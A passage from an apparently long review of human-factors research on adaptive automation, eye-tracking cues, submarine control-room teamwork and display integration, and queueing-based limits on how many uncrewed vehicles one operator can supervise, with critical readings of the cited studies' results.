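Across all the data, the estimates had almost no relationship to the model's values. Fortune and colleagues attribute this to the model's timing, which is plausible because an operator who replies six seconds late creates two errors even if the algorithm works perfectly. But even on the agreed moments, the algorithm missed the 5% target in all four tests, and its errors were mostly larger for new tasks than for new people, although they describe it as robust across both.

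One result looks much better. For the same people on day two, the error on the agreed moments was below half a percent in the normal and heavy workload conditions, though it was 155% in the light one. The averages and spreads in the paper suggest why. The model's value was either 0 or 4 in the normal and heavy conditions, and either 0 or 2 in the light one. The network's output fits a rule of outputting roughly 4 whenever someone spoke, which would be right in the normal and heavy conditions but double the model's value in the light one. If so, the network had learned to detect speech, which the algorithm had already done in its third step, and was not grading how demanding the speech was.

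Adding breathing rate and filler sounds such as "uh" raised the correlation by less than 0.01. Treating silence as zero workload is also risky, because an operator may stop answering the radio when there is nothing to say or when too much is happening at once. A system that relied on voice alone would respond to both in the same way.

### The closed loop

Adaptive automation repeatedly makes such estimates of the operator's workload and compares them with a high and a low limit. The system takes over a task or simplifies the display when workload is above the high limit, and gives a task back when workload is below the low limit.

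The lower workload limit guards against boredom and lapses of attention from too little work. Over months, skills also fade without practice. Vogl and colleagues use a model in which performance holds up across a middle range of demand and falls when demand is too low or too high. A drop in performance alone is therefore a poor guide for adjusting automation, because taking work away from a bored operator would make the problem worse.

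A loop that reacts too quickly can switch back and forth. Suppose the system takes over a task when the operator's workload rises above 70 on a 100-point scale and gives it back when the workload falls below 40. If answering the radio accounts for 35 points and the operator is at 72, the system takes the radio and the workload drops to 37. The system then gives the radio back, so the workload returns to 72 and the operator has had to work out twice who is answering the calls.

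Designers can prevent this by setting the limits further apart than the largest change in workload any one task causes. They can also require the system to wait a minimum time between changes in automation, or average the workload over a longer period. All of these leave an overloaded operator without help for longer. Physiological signals add further delay. Fortune and colleagues held each workload level for five minutes in one test because the signals need about that long to respond. A loop that acted on them every few seconds would often be correcting a problem that had already passed.

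Vogl and colleagues used a calculated workload in their experiment rather than physiological measurements, because they regard turning noisy physiological signals into decisions about automation as technically infeasible at present.

### A test with Army aviators

Vogl and colleagues tested what should happen when a system determines that a task should pass between the pilot and the automation. The 24 participants, all qualified Army aviators, averaged 39 years of age and about 2,590 flying hours. Each did four ten-minute sessions on a desktop simulation, with four tasks to do at once: cancelling warning lights, retuning radios in response to calls, keeping a drifting circle on a target and balancing fuel between tanks.

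The researchers had calculated a workload value for all 192 combinations of events in the simulation. The system looked up the value for the current combination, and could also use the simulation's script to predict events five seconds ahead. When workload crossed a limit, it picked the job whose transfer to the automation would help most. The automation was deliberately imperfect, scoring about 80% on three of the jobs and 85% on the fourth, so handing everything over was not always wise.

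In the two sessions with voluntary handoffs, a switch changed colour to suggest a transfer and the pilot decided whether to make it. In the two with forced handoffs, the system made the transfer and the pilot could not refuse or reverse it. In one session of each kind, the pilot also had a panel showing the estimated workload and the limits, and could partly adjust how the system made its decisions. The panel was hidden in the other two sessions.

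The table gives the averages. Vogl and colleagues reversed the sign of the three performance scores so that a higher number meant more workload. The table shows these scores with their original sign, so higher is better. The situation awareness scores come from SAGAT and run from 0 to 1.

| Measure | Panel hidden, forced | Panel hidden, voluntary | Panel shown, forced | Panel shown, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
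| NASA-TLX workload | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Workload rating during task (1–10) | 5.4 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Radio score | 47.7 | 61.7 | 40.8 | 76.7 |
| Warning light score | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Perception | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Comprehension | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |

The pilots' workload was about the same in all four sessions. Neither the panel nor the type of handoff had a significant effect on self-reported workload (NASA-TLX scores and ratings during the task) or on the physiological measures (pupil size and heart rate variability).

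Voluntary handoffs improved the radio score and comprehension, and both effects were large. Pilots also spent less time watching the fuel task while the machine was doing it. Vogl and colleagues interpret this as a sign of trust, although the pilots' own trust ratings did not change significantly. Forced handoffs gave better perception scores, and the type of handoff made no significant difference to projection.

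The questions may partly explain the comprehension result. One asked which tasks had been automated in the previous round, and a pilot who had flipped the switches would remember that better. The forced sessions also took away all control over the automation, so the experiment compares having a choice with having none. It does not show whether pilots would do just as well with forced handoffs that they could cancel.

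The findings about the panel are harder to accept. Vogl and colleagues conclude that it raised workload, mainly because it made multitasking and monitoring worse, and they recommend hiding it by default. But on average, pilots did better on both with the panel displayed. The researchers may have forgotten that the signs were reversed when they interpreted the analysis. They also conclude that hiding the panel improved comprehension and projection. The averages support this for comprehension, but projection was clearly better with the panel displayed. Until someone resolves these contradictions, the report is a weak reason to hide information from pilots.

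The experiment also had no session without adaptive automation, so it can help a designer choose between ways of handing over a task but cannot show whether pilots were better off with the system than with fixed automation or none. Vogl and colleagues do not report how often the system passed a task back and forth, which would have been useful for setting the limits.

### Cues triggered by an eye tracker

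A simpler kind of loop doesn't estimate workload. It checks whether the operator has looked at something important and, if not, draws attention to it. *Eyes on the Mission* (Jei, Demir and Sasangohar, 2026) tested this with 25 volunteers from a university's officer training corps and its student veterans' association. Their average age was 22, and six belonged to a cadet drill team not affiliated with a service branch.

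Each participant acted as a mission commander protecting a convoy. Three simulated operators flew uncrewed aircraft ahead of the convoy to look for missile sites. The commander could hold the convoy, change its route, move aircraft or ask for a radar plane. Three 70-inch screens and a tabletop display showed the information. Twice in each session, the experimenters took the commander away to do another task, then brought them back to a situation that needed a decision.

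An eye tracker recorded where the commander looked on the main map screen. If an aircraft was destroyed, for example, and the commander had not looked at the relevant area within three seconds, a warning message appeared. Other missed events made an indicator turn red or a box flash. No cue appeared if the commander was already looking at the relevant area. Each participant did one session with the cues and one without.

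Performance was a score out of 100, with half depending on the convoy's remaining health, 35% on the time taken and 15% on reporting late strikes. Overall, scores were significantly higher with the cues, but the gain appeared only among participants who did the session without cues first. Those who started with the cues did about equally well in both sessions.

Practice alone does not explain this result. If the cues had no effect, the people who had them first should have scored better in their second session, without them. They did not, perhaps because the cues helped about as much as one session's practice. Jei and colleagues favour another explanation, that the cues mainly help people who already know the task. With only about a dozen people in each group, the experiment cannot separate these explanations or rule out that a chance difference between the groups contributed.

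The cues did not significantly change how quickly commanders made decisions after an interruption. The median time for complex decisions was 7 seconds with the cues and 11 without, and for simple decisions it was 5 and 4. Pupil size did not change in any area of the screen, so there is no sign that the cues reduced mental effort. Only two of the 16 comparisons of gaze were significant, which is weak evidence of an effect. With the cues, participants spent less time looking at the bar showing the convoy's health, and looked at it for shorter periods. Jei and colleagues suggest that participants needed to watch the bar less because the convoy was taking less damage.

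Participants found the cues unobtrusive, and 88% reported not noticing them. Jei and colleagues count this as an advantage because flashing alerts often annoy people, but it also makes the improvement harder to explain. They suggest that cues can influence people who are not aware of them, but several participants said in interviews that the messages had prompted them to move aircraft. Perhaps most people noticed the messages without realising that they were the difference between the two sessions.

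For two of the 25 participants, the researchers could not calibrate the eye tracker properly and had to discard the session with cues. A working command post would have to plan for people whose eyes are hard to track. The system also counts anything a commander looks at as noticed, so no cue appears if the commander glances at the right part of the map while thinking about something else, even though a cue would be useful then.

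Lim and colleagues had earlier tried a gaze-informed control station with 30 volunteers at a South Korean university, who each handled six simulated aircraft and 170 brief target tasks. The new station raised the share of tasks completed from 95.4% to 97.3%, and the share done correctly from 88.4% to 90.4%. Each gain amounts to about three more tasks per person. Pupils were 3% smaller, which suggests less effort. But the eyes moved faster, although Lim and colleagues had predicted that they would slow down. Blinking and the share of time the gaze was at rest did not change significantly.

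Tracking the operators' gaze is unlikely to have produced these gains. Only one of the station's four new features used it, to recommend which aircraft to deal with next. The other three used colours and a countdown to show how much time was left for each task, and participants rated a change in screen colour as far more helpful than the recommendation. The paper also describes the order of the sessions as random in one place but lists the old station first in another. If everyone used the old station first, practice could account for much of the improvement.

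## How a submarine control room crew builds its picture

Most experiments described so far put one person at one console. In the track management studies, each student had the contacts already plotted on a display. On a submarine, a crew has to produce those plots from faint sounds and an occasional look through the periscope. The quality of the tactical picture therefore depends on both how good each person's findings are and how quickly they reach whoever needs them next.

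### From first detection to a track

Suppose a trawler comes within range of a dived British submarine. The submarine uses passive sonar, which listens without giving away the submarine's position. The trawler's noise appears as a line on a "waterfall" display, which shows the bearing of each sound over time. A sonar operator who judges the line to be a vessel asks the sonar controller for permission to designate it as a contact. The operator then starts sending the contact's bearings, which submariners call "cuts", to a target motion analysis operator.

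In *Better Together?*, Stanton and Roberts describe the rest of the process. The sonar operator analyses the sound to classify the contact and estimate its speed. The motion analyst combines the speed with the cuts to produce a "solution", an estimate of the trawler's range, course and speed. The operations officer checks the solution and keeps the officer of the watch informed. The officer of the watch decides where the submarine goes, and a ship control operator carries out the order.

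If the submarine is at periscope depth, the periscope operator can look along the bearing, confirm that the contact is a trawler and estimate its range. Visual solutions are usually more accurate than those from passive sonar, but a raised mast may be seen. Someone also has to recognise that the vessel in the periscope is the source of the noise on the sonar, or the picture will show two vessels instead of one. The Australian simulator's track manager checks solutions and ranks contacts, whereas the British crew splits this supervision between the operations officer and the sonar controller.

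The picture matters most when the submarine comes up from deep water, because a ship overhead could hit it. *Better Together?* treats this ascent as one of three standard operations, and *Defining the methodological challenges and opportunities for an effective science* describes the steps. The officer of the watch briefs the crew, and the submarine adjusts its ballast. It then turns to "clear stern arcs", which means listening to the area behind it that its sonar otherwise can't cover. If an unexpected contact appears in the area ahead or is moving towards it, the crew cancels the ascent and returns to a depth below the deepest ship's hull.

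### Why bearings leave the range uncertain

A bearing gives the direction to a contact but not its distance. Taking more bearings does not settle the distance while the submarine holds a steady course and speed, because many combinations of contact ranges, courses and speeds fit the bearings equally well.

Suppose the submarine is heading north at 5 knots and hears a contact due east, on a bearing of 090 degrees. Six minutes later the bearing is 079. The table gives three possible contacts, all heading north. Distances are rounded, and the time needed to turn is ignored.

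| Starting range | Contact's speed | Bearing after 6 minutes | After 12 minutes, submarine still heading north | After 12 minutes, submarine heading south since minute 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 yards | 10 knots | 079 | 068 | 051 |
| 10,000 yards | 15 knots | 079 | 068 | 059 |
| 15,000 yards | 20 knots | 079 | 068 | 062 |

If the submarine keeps going north, the analyst can't tell which row is right, however many bearings they collect, because bearings depend only on the contact's position relative to the submarine. If that position starts at **r**, the contact's velocity is **v** and the submarine's is **u**, then after time *t* the relative position is **r** + (**v** − **u**)*t*. Doubling both **r** and (**v** − **u**) doubles the distance at every moment but leaves the bearing unchanged. Both are doubled in the second row, where the contact's speed relative to the submarine is 10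 knots instead of 5.

Turning the submarine helps the crew distinguish a near contact from a far one when both fit the same bearings. The submarine's own movement is a known distance, and it shifts the bearing of a near contact more than that of a far one. According to Stanton and Roberts, the officer of the watch can order a change of course for this purpose. Because bearings contain errors, one turn may narrow the range estimate without settling it. Turning also takes time that the crew may not have.

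The alternative is to get the speed from another source. If the sonar operator estimates that the contact is making 10 knots, the first row must be right and the range is 5,000 yards. An error of 5 knots in that estimate puts the range off by 5,000 yards. The motion analyst therefore depends heavily on the sonar operator, who sits in another room in the traditional British layout.

### Mapping the crew's conversations

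The University of Southampton studied this dependence in its Command Team Experimental Testbed (ComTET), a programme funded by the UK Ministry of Defence. Its simulator runs on modified software from the commercial game *Dangerous Waters* (University of Southampton, 2020). In its scenarios, crews return to periscope depth, work close inshore, or track a priority contact while dived. Each scenario has an easier and a harder version. The harder one has more contacts, and they behave in more complicated ways.

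The researchers recorded and transcribed what the crews said, then used Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork (EAST) to turn the transcripts into three networks. The social network links people who spoke to each other. The information network links the items they talked about, such as bearing, range and speed. The task network links jobs that depend on each other; for example, a crew must have a solution before refining it.

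Most measures of these networks are simple ratios. Nine people have 72 possible one-way links between them. In the easier ascent to periscope depth with the traditional layout, the crew used 33 of these, so the social network had a density of 0.46. EAST is good at identifying who is overloaded and who is waiting. It misses most of what people communicate by pointing or glancing at a neighbour's screen, and it does not measure whether the resulting picture is correct.

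The traditional layout has a separate sound room because sonar operators once worked entirely by ear and needed quiet. A speed estimate goes from the sonar operator to the sonar controller, then to the operations officer in the control room, and finally to the motion analyst. *Up periscope*, which examined ten teams, found that the sonar controller and operations officer were the busiest people in the crew, and that the link between them was a potential bottleneck, especially under high demand.

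Roberts and colleagues report that a speed estimate could take more than 15 minutes to be used in a solution if the people relaying it were busy. A trawler making 10 knots covers about 5,000 yards in that time. Only one sonar operator could talk to the sonar controller at a time, so others held back information or forgot it. The officer of the watch had to keep asking for information while supervising two rooms. Because the consoles faced outwards, it was also hard to see who was struggling.

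### Moving the seats and removing two people

In *Better Together?*, Stanton and Roberts tested a layout meant to remove the bottleneck. They put everyone in one room, with the sonar operators beside the motion analysts and the sonar controller beside the operations officer. Once the supervisors had approved a contact, a sonar operator could discuss it directly with an analyst. The participants were nine serving Royal Navy submariners, eight of whom had also taken part in the baseline study of the traditional layout many months earlier. The team ran all six scenarios in the new layout, then repeated them with one sonar operator and one motion analyst instead of two of each.

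The table gives the number of tasks the researchers counted in each scenario, with changes to the submarine's own course and depth in brackets. These figures are sums of the paper's counts for individual tasks. The paper's printed totals differ from these sums in five of the 18 cases. The largest difference is for the harder inshore scenario in the old layout, where the printed total is 70 but the individual counts add up to 88.

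| Scenario | Old layout, nine people | New layout, nine people | New layout, seven people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to periscope depth, easier | 37 (5) | 37 (7) | 31 (8) |
| Return to periscope depth, harder | 50 (2) | 77 (7) | 44 (10) |
| Inshore, easier | 70 (6) | 88 (15) | 71 (12) |
| Inshore, harder | 88 (6) | 94 (9) | 95 (10) |
| Dived tracking, easier | 82 (1) | 71 (12) | 69 (12) |
| Dived tracking, harder | 80 (8) | 108 (19) | 65 (10) |

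With the full crew of nine, the new layout did best in the harder scenarios. In the harder ascent to periscope depth, the crew generated 12 solutions instead of eight and refined them ten times instead of twice. The crew also talked more in five of the six scenarios. Much of the extra talk in the tracking scenarios was about the priority contact, so it was probably useful.

Stanton and Roberts describe the drop in tasks with a crew of seven as "quite small". The total fell only slightly, but it includes steering, which the smaller crew did more often than the original crew in every scenario. Excluding steering, the number of tasks was 24% to 30% lower than with the old layout in four of the six scenarios, even though the crew of seven had the benefit of the new layout. Stanton and Roberts suggest that frequent steering could mean either that the officer of the watch trusted the picture more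 or that the crew had more contacts than it could process and was steering away from them. The second explanation seems likelier for a crew that had just lost two members.

How much the smaller crew lost depended on the operation. Inshore, the periscope supplied reliable information and the smaller crew kept up. It had more trouble when it relied on sonar. During the harder ascent, which involved 12 contacts, the researchers counted two sonar detections by the smaller crew and eight by the full crew in the same layout. The smaller crew also generated seven solutions, so these counts are not the number of vessels each crew found, but detecting less is a particular concern during an ascent.

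Stanton and Roberts argue that the smaller crew changed its strategy under pressure. They say the operators built the picture among themselves in easy scenarios, but in hard ones reached capacity, talked less, and left senior people to set priorities. The claim that they talked less conflicts with the paper's own figures, in which the seven-person crew exchanged more messages in the harder version of every operation. The argument about senior people is better supported, because the officer of the watch and the operations officer communicated much more in the harder scenarios.

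Stanton and Roberts acknowledge that a single team can't support statistical tests. The team also worked through the same set of scenarios in the same order of conditions, and had a different commander from the one in the baseline study. Practice could account for some of the improvement with nine people, but it would make the decline with seven harder to dismiss.

Roberts and colleagues recruited ten teams for each later study, mostly students and people from industry who received eight hours of training, with one team of serving submariners as a reference. *Better Together?* was a small part of this work, which by 2019 had involved more than 350 participants. *The effects of team co-location and reduced crewing on team communication characteristics* found that sitting together relieved the bottleneck between the sonar controller and the operations officer. *Block off* (Stanton and Roberts,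 2020) found that teams completed more tasks in the new layout, and that smaller crews talked more among themselves but dropped tasks under high demand. The main findings from the one expert team therefore seem to hold more widely.

The amount of talk is an awkward measure of success, however. *Better Together?* treats more talk as evidence that the layout increased the crew's capacity. Roberts and colleagues report that smaller crews talked much less in easy scenarios, and present this as evidence that the layout removed clutter. Either interpretation may be right for its own case, but if both more and less talk count as improvement, a navy cannot use the amount of talk to judge whether a layout works.

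The last layout in the series was a circle with everyone facing inwards, large shared screens and an electronic table in the middle. *Returning to periscope depth in a circular control room configuration* (Stanton, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) examined it during an ascent. According to Roberts and colleagues, the officer of the watch asked for information much less often but still received plenty, because he could see what everyone was doing. The operations officer could compare the sonar and periscope displays side by side when deciding whether two contacts were the same ship. The shared screens were introduced with the circle, so it is unclear how much the seating contributed.

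Josten concludes from this research that the new layouts significantly improve team performance. That is too strong if performance means an accurate picture, because a crew could generate twice as many solutions and get them all wrong. *Block off* calls for future research to compare its findings with objective measures of performance.

### Sharing data between consoles

Michailovs and colleagues, in Australia, did measure accuracy, and they changed what was on the screens as well as where people sat. They compared two sets of displays in their simulator. In the low-integration set, which imitates current submarines, information stays on the console that produced it. For example, the sonar console shows how fast a contact's bearing is changing, but the motion analyst's console does not. The sonar operator's notes and the track manager's colour coding also stay on those operators' consoles,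 so anyone else who needs them has to ask. In the high-integration set, each console shows whatever its operator needs, whoever produced it.

The researchers worried that high integration might not help, because fuller screens could distract or overload people. The crew also can't overhear data that just appear on another screen. When a sonar operator reports a contact aloud, everyone in the room learns that it is of interest and can notice if the report conflicts with something they know.

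To compare the crews' pictures, Michailovs and colleagues devised a tactical picture error score, in which lower is better. For every contact at each moment, it takes the distance between the crew's estimated position and the true one, and multiplies this by a weight for the contact's priority. It adds a penalty for delay in producing a solution, so a crew can't get a good score by waiting until it is sure.

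The priority weight is the product of four numbers:

| Feature | Lowest weight (1) | Higher weights |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Merchant ship | Fishing vessel 2, warship 3 |
| Range | Over 10,000 yards | 5,000 to 10,000 yards 2, under 5,000 yards 3 |
| Course | Opening (moving away) | More if closing |
| Behaviour | Steady course | More if zigzagging |

A trawler 7,000 yards away and moving off on a steady course has a weight of 2 × 2 × 1 × 1 = 4. A 500-yard error in its position therefore adds as much to the score as a 2,000-yard error in the position of a distant merchant ship with a weight of 1. If the trawler were 4,000 yards away, its weight would be 6.

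These weights involve judgement. A merchant ship 4,000 yards away and a warship 12,000 yards away both get a weight of 3 if they are opening on steady courses. A captain worried about collision would probably care more about the merchant ship, and one gathering intelligence would care more about the warship. Still, unlike a count of messages, the score measures what the crew is there to produce.

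Sixteen teams of six people from the local community, with an average age of 29, took part in the first study. They trained and worked for nine hours in one day, half of the teams with low integration and half with high. *The Impact of Information Integration in a Simulation of Future Submarine Command* (2021) reports that teams with high integration built a more accurate picture, and their members had better situation awareness and lower workload. A team of six from the Australian naval base HMAS Stirling also took part. One team is too few to estimate how much integration would help serving personnel, though it is enough to show that they can work in the simulator.

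Each novice team also worked for an hour in each of two console layouts. Michailovs, Pond and colleagues (2019) found in *Team Performance in a Simulated Maritime Control Room* that layout made no difference to team performance, workload, awareness or anything else they measured.

The two programmes changed different things, which may explain why this result seems to contradict Southampton's. In Southampton's old layout, the crew was split between two rooms and operators had to communicate through their supervisors. The new layout removed both the wall and that rule, so much of the benefit may have come from letting sonar operators and analysts talk directly, wherever they sat. A navy could test this on its existing submarines by giving operators and analysts a shared voice channel, which would be much cheaper than moving a bulkhead.

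### A second study with weaker results

In their second study, Michailovs and colleagues gave a heavier task load to 16 teams of five novices, who were 26 years old on average. They also changed both sets of displays and added a detection response task as another measure of workload.

Situation awareness was again better with high integration, as was a rating that combines workload with usability. Integration also affected results on the detection response task. But the study did not replicate the other findings on self-reported workload, and not all the effects on team performance appeared again.

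Michailovs and colleagues point out that the displays differed between the studies. The load and team size differed too, so the reason the effects disappeared can't be determined from these results. Perhaps the second version of the high-integration displays was worse, or the second low-integration version was better. Integration may also help a moderately busy crew more than a very busy one. The finding that shared data improves awareness is the most secure, because both studies support it. The evidence for a more accurate picture comes mainly from the first study.

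Integration also changes who does the work. In *The effect of information integration on team communication*, Michailovs and Pond (2025) applied EAST to novice teams using the two kinds of display. Team members who were more central to the network reported higher workload, which fits the Southampton researchers' findings about the sonar controller and the operations officer. High integration changed how central each person was, what information people shared and how workload was distributed, but not the overall structure of the networks. Designers who relieve one overloaded person should therefore check whether the work has shifted to someone else, because a team average could easily hide this.

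### Combining sensors on one display

A next step is to give one operator a display that combines several sensors. Designers have produced a proof of concept for sonar and target motion analysis using ecological interface design, which tries to make the physical limits of a problem visible. For a contact like the one in the bearings example, such a display might draw all the possible combinations of range and speed, and let the operator watch the set shrink when the submarine turns or a speed estimate arrives. This could help keep an analyst from treating one plausible solution as the only one.

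A submarine risks detection every time it raises a mast above the water, so navies want one mast to carry both the optronics, which collect images, and the equipment that picks up other vessels' radar. If both sets of data arrive at once, one person may have to do what used to be two jobs.

*An Investigation Into How an Integrated User Interface and Virtual Reality Affects...* (Bolton, Allison and colleagues, 2023) describes a planned experiment on operators' performance with 52 novices. Each would work with images alone and with images plus radar data, both on ordinary monitors and in a room with the surroundings projected on four walls. The paper contains no results, but it cites an earlier report for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), in which an integrated display did better than a conventional one on several subjective measures.

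The plan includes objective measures of the accuracy of operators' solutions and the time they take, but its measure of awareness is weaker. Bolton and colleagues say their questionnaire follows SAGAT, but it mostly asks people to rate their own awareness from 1 to 6 after the scenario instead of testing what they know. An immersive room might well make people feel more aware without improving their actual awareness, and this questionnaire would not reveal the difference.

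Some of the follow-up work may never become public. Dstl has a second simulator at its Portsdown West site, which Defence Online describes as a place to generate more sensitive data. Companies have supplied this simulator with prototype displays that merge information from different sensors.

### Designing the submarine around the crew and its software

Gladman, a naval architect at the engineering company Expleo UK, argued in 2026 that a navy cannot design a submarine first and add autonomy afterwards. In the traditional model, the submarine's sensors collect information, and the crew interprets it and decides what to do. Once software takes part in decisions, it may be unclear at any moment who is in control. Gladman wants designers to define clear boundaries, predictable handovers and an unmistakable way to override the software. He thinks these requirements affect the vessel's control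 spaces and structure as well as its software, so naval architects have to address them from the start.

This opinion piece offers no data, but the history of the sound room supports part of its argument. The wall stayed after it was no longer needed because it was already in the submarine, and structural decisions like this can evidently affect how a crew communicates for decades. Periscopes also constrained the layout. A traditional periscope passes through the hull, so the control room had to be underneath it. An optronic mast sends its images electronically, which gives architects more choice about where to put the control room.

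The Australian results suggest that the argument has limits. In the first study, changing the displays improved the picture but changing the layout did not, and a navy can replace the displays on an old submarine. Gladman might reply that merging data is a modest change compared with software that makes decisions. Neither programme tested that kind of software with a full crew, so his stronger claim still lacks evidence.

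The US Navy seems to be taking the incremental approach that worries Gladman. Naval News' *U.S. Navy Begins Search for Machine Learning Combat Assistants on Submarines* describes a request to industry for additions to AN/BYG-1, the combat control system on American and Australian submarines. The request includes new software every thirteen weeks and decision aids that use machine learning. Frequent updates would let engineers correct mistakes quickly, but crews would have to keep relearning what the software can do, and a submarine on a long patrol may fall several versions behind.

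### Recent trials

Public reports from 2025 and 2026 contain little data on how such aids affect a submarine crew. *America's Stealth Sub Revolution* (2025) says the US Office of Naval Research was testing AI systems to assist sonar operators, but gives no results. NAVSEA's *U.S. Demonstrates Advanced Submarine Combat Control System Technology for UK Counterparts* (2026) describes sailors from USS Hartford operating AN/BYG-1 in a shore-based trainer for British visitors. This was a demonstration of the system, not a test of an AI aid.

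Sailors are also trying generative AI. In a contest held by Submarine Force Atlantic (2026), they used it to reduce paperwork, automate technical tracking and improve combat readiness. One of the five winners serves on the attack submarine Oklahoma. These uses could free up time, but they are quite different from judging whether a faint line on a waterfall display is a trawler.

The most detailed figures come from aircraft that hunt submarines. In July 2026, US Navy helicopters near Hawaii dropped floating sonar sensors called sonobuoys, and Lockheed Martin's SensorMAX software helped the crews identify the sounds they picked up. Lockheed Martin said a crew could handle eight sonobuoy feeds at once, twice as many as with older equipment (Peck, 2026, *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter*). When the software did not recognise a sound, operators on the ground labelled it, retrained the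 model in under five minutes and sent the update to the helicopter.

A Lockheed Martin engineer told Fabey that initial identification "performed better than expected" (*AI-enhanced sonar system proves effective in naval exercise*). The reports do not record how many contacts the software got wrong or how often the crew caught the errors. Fast retraining makes the operator's label more important, because a wrong label would spread to every aircraft that received the update.

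Submarine crews may soon have more sensors of their own to manage. The Royal Navy (2025) has launched and recovered uncrewed underwater vehicles through a submarine's torpedo tube in the Mediterranean. If these vehicles send back contacts, someone in the control room will have to merge them with the sonar and periscope data. That job already overloads the operations officer.

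## How many uncrewed vehicles one person can supervise

A submarine's operations officer gets overloaded because several people need the officer's attention at once. An operator in charge of several uncrewed vehicles has much the same problem, and researchers have tried to calculate in advance how many vehicles are too many. They use the term "fan-out" for the number of vehicles one operator can keep usefully employed.

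### Calculating fan-out

Suppose a vehicle can run alone for 120 seconds before it needs the operator, who then spends 30 seconds giving it a new route. The 120 seconds are its neglect time (NT) and the 30 seconds are its interaction time (IT). Each cycle lasts 150 seconds and takes up 30 seconds of the operator's time, so the operator can fit in 150/30 = 5 vehicles. In general:

fan-out = (NT + IT)/IT = NT/IT + 1

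This works only if each vehicle needs attention at the moment the operator finishes with the one before. Real vehicles don't take turns, and when two need help together, one of them waits. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore added a waiting time (WT):

fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

With 30 seconds of waiting, the answer drops from 5 to 120/60 + 1 = 3.

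The formula makes most sense when a vehicle's wait also wastes the operator's time. If a vehicle sits idle for 30 seconds because the operator hasn't noticed it, and no other vehicle gets attention meanwhile, each stop takes 60 seconds of the operator's time instead of 30. If the vehicle waits because the operator is busy with another one, the operator loses no time, but the wait harms the mission by leaving an aircraft circling or a ground vehicle sitting in the open. Cummings and Mitchell count both kinds of wait against capacity, and they offer the result as an upper limit, not a forecast.

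### How quickly waits grow

The simplest model of a queue gives the average wait as IT × ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of time the operator is busy. With an interaction time of 30 seconds:

| Operator busy | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 50% | 30 seconds |
| 60% | 45 seconds |
| 70% | 70 seconds |
| 80% | 120 seconds |
| 90% | 270 seconds |

Each vehicle in the example needs 20% of the operator's time. Three vehicles keep the operator busy 60% of the time, and adding a fourth raises the average wait from 45 seconds to 120. A fifth would bring the operator to 100%, and the queue would grow without limit. A fan-out of five is therefore the point of breakdown and too many to plan for. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time.

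This model assumes that vehicles need help at random moments, independently of each other, and that the operator takes them in order. It also assumes that interaction times vary widely around their average, and that a long queue doesn't reduce the number of new requests. The last assumption is plainly wrong for a small fleet, because a vehicle that is already waiting can't join the queue again. Queueing theory has another version for a fixed number of machines, which engineers have long used for mechanics tending factory equipment. With the same 120 and 30 seconds, it gives these results:

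| Vehicles | Operator busy | Average wait | Vehicles running alone, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55% | 14 seconds | 2.2 |
| 4 | 69% | 24 seconds | 2.8 |
| 5 | 80% | 37 seconds | 3.2 |
| 6 | 88% | 54 seconds | 3.5 |
| 8 | 97% | 98 seconds | 3.9 |

The waits are much shorter than in the first model, but each extra vehicle contributes less. The operator can restart only one vehicle every 30 seconds, and each then runs for 120 seconds, so no fleet can average more than four vehicles running unattended. Going from six vehicles to eight adds less than half a vehicle's worth of work.

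Independence is a more dangerous assumption in military work, because a failed radio link or a strong gust can stop all five vehicles at once. The last vehicle then waits two minutes for help, even if the operator had been idle all morning. An average taken over a quiet day would hide this delay.

### Waits that nobody notices

Cummings and Mitchell measured waiting times with 12 people, nine of whom were serving officers or members of an officer training corps. None had operated a real uncrewed aircraft. Each supervised four simulated aircraft attacking air defences in two sessions, one with seven events that required replanning and one with 13. The aircraft flew planned routes by themselves, and the operator changed the plans and released weapons.

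Three participants used each of four schedule displays. The simplest was a table of text. The second showed the same information as a timeline. The third also highlighted periods when several aircraft would need attention, and suggested changes to the schedule. The fourth used the plain timeline, but the software armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

Aircraft waited an average of 35 seconds in a queue, but 264 seconds when the operator had not noticed that they needed help. Unnoticed waits made up 63% of all waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. Including waiting time cut the calculated number of aircraft one person could supervise by 36% with the software that fired by itself, and by up to 67% with the other displays.

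The display that suggested schedule changes did badly in the harder session. Its users became absorbed in smoothing out busy periods the software had predicted, and neglected aircraft that needed immediate help. According to the formula, they couldn't properly handle even the four aircraft they had.

Three people per display is too few to trust these percentages. Every operator had exactly four aircraft, so the experiment calculated limits on the number of aircraft without testing them. Cummings and Mitchell classed a wait as unnoticed when a problem existed and the operator was inactive, which could include someone who was thinking without using the mouse. Even if they overcounted, unnoticed waits were a large part of the problem. Faster command entry would shorten the queue but would not help an aircraft that the operator has forgotten.

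### Why estimates run high

Neglect time is hard to measure. Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, began by placing simulated search robots at random and timing how long they ran before they got stuck or reached their destination. This overestimated how long people would leave the robots alone. Users redirected a robot early when they saw a dead end coming, or gave it only short trips because they didn't trust it with long ones.

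Olsen and Wood therefore switched to "activity time", which runs from a command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command. Fan-out is then activity time divided by interaction time. They also suggested a simple way to measure fan-out, which is to give someone far more robots than they can handle and count how many are active on average.

Interaction time isn't fixed either. Olsen and Wood divide it into choosing which robot needs help, remembering what that robot was doing, working out a solution, and entering the command. Choosing takes longer when there are more robots, and remembering takes longer when they are in different situations. If these delays raise interaction time in the example from 30 seconds to 40, fan-out falls from five to four. Olsen and Wood found that entering the command, the step designers like to improve, is a minor part of the total with several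 robots.

The model in *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) splits neglect time into how long a robot can manage alone and how long its operator thinks it can. If a vehicle can run alone for 120 seconds but the operator checks on it after 60, the operator will manage three vehicles instead of five. An operator who expects vehicles to run longer than they can also wastes capacity, because stopped vehicles are left standing. In the study's experiment, the two most common fan-out models overestimated how many robots people could handle, and the new model was more accurate.

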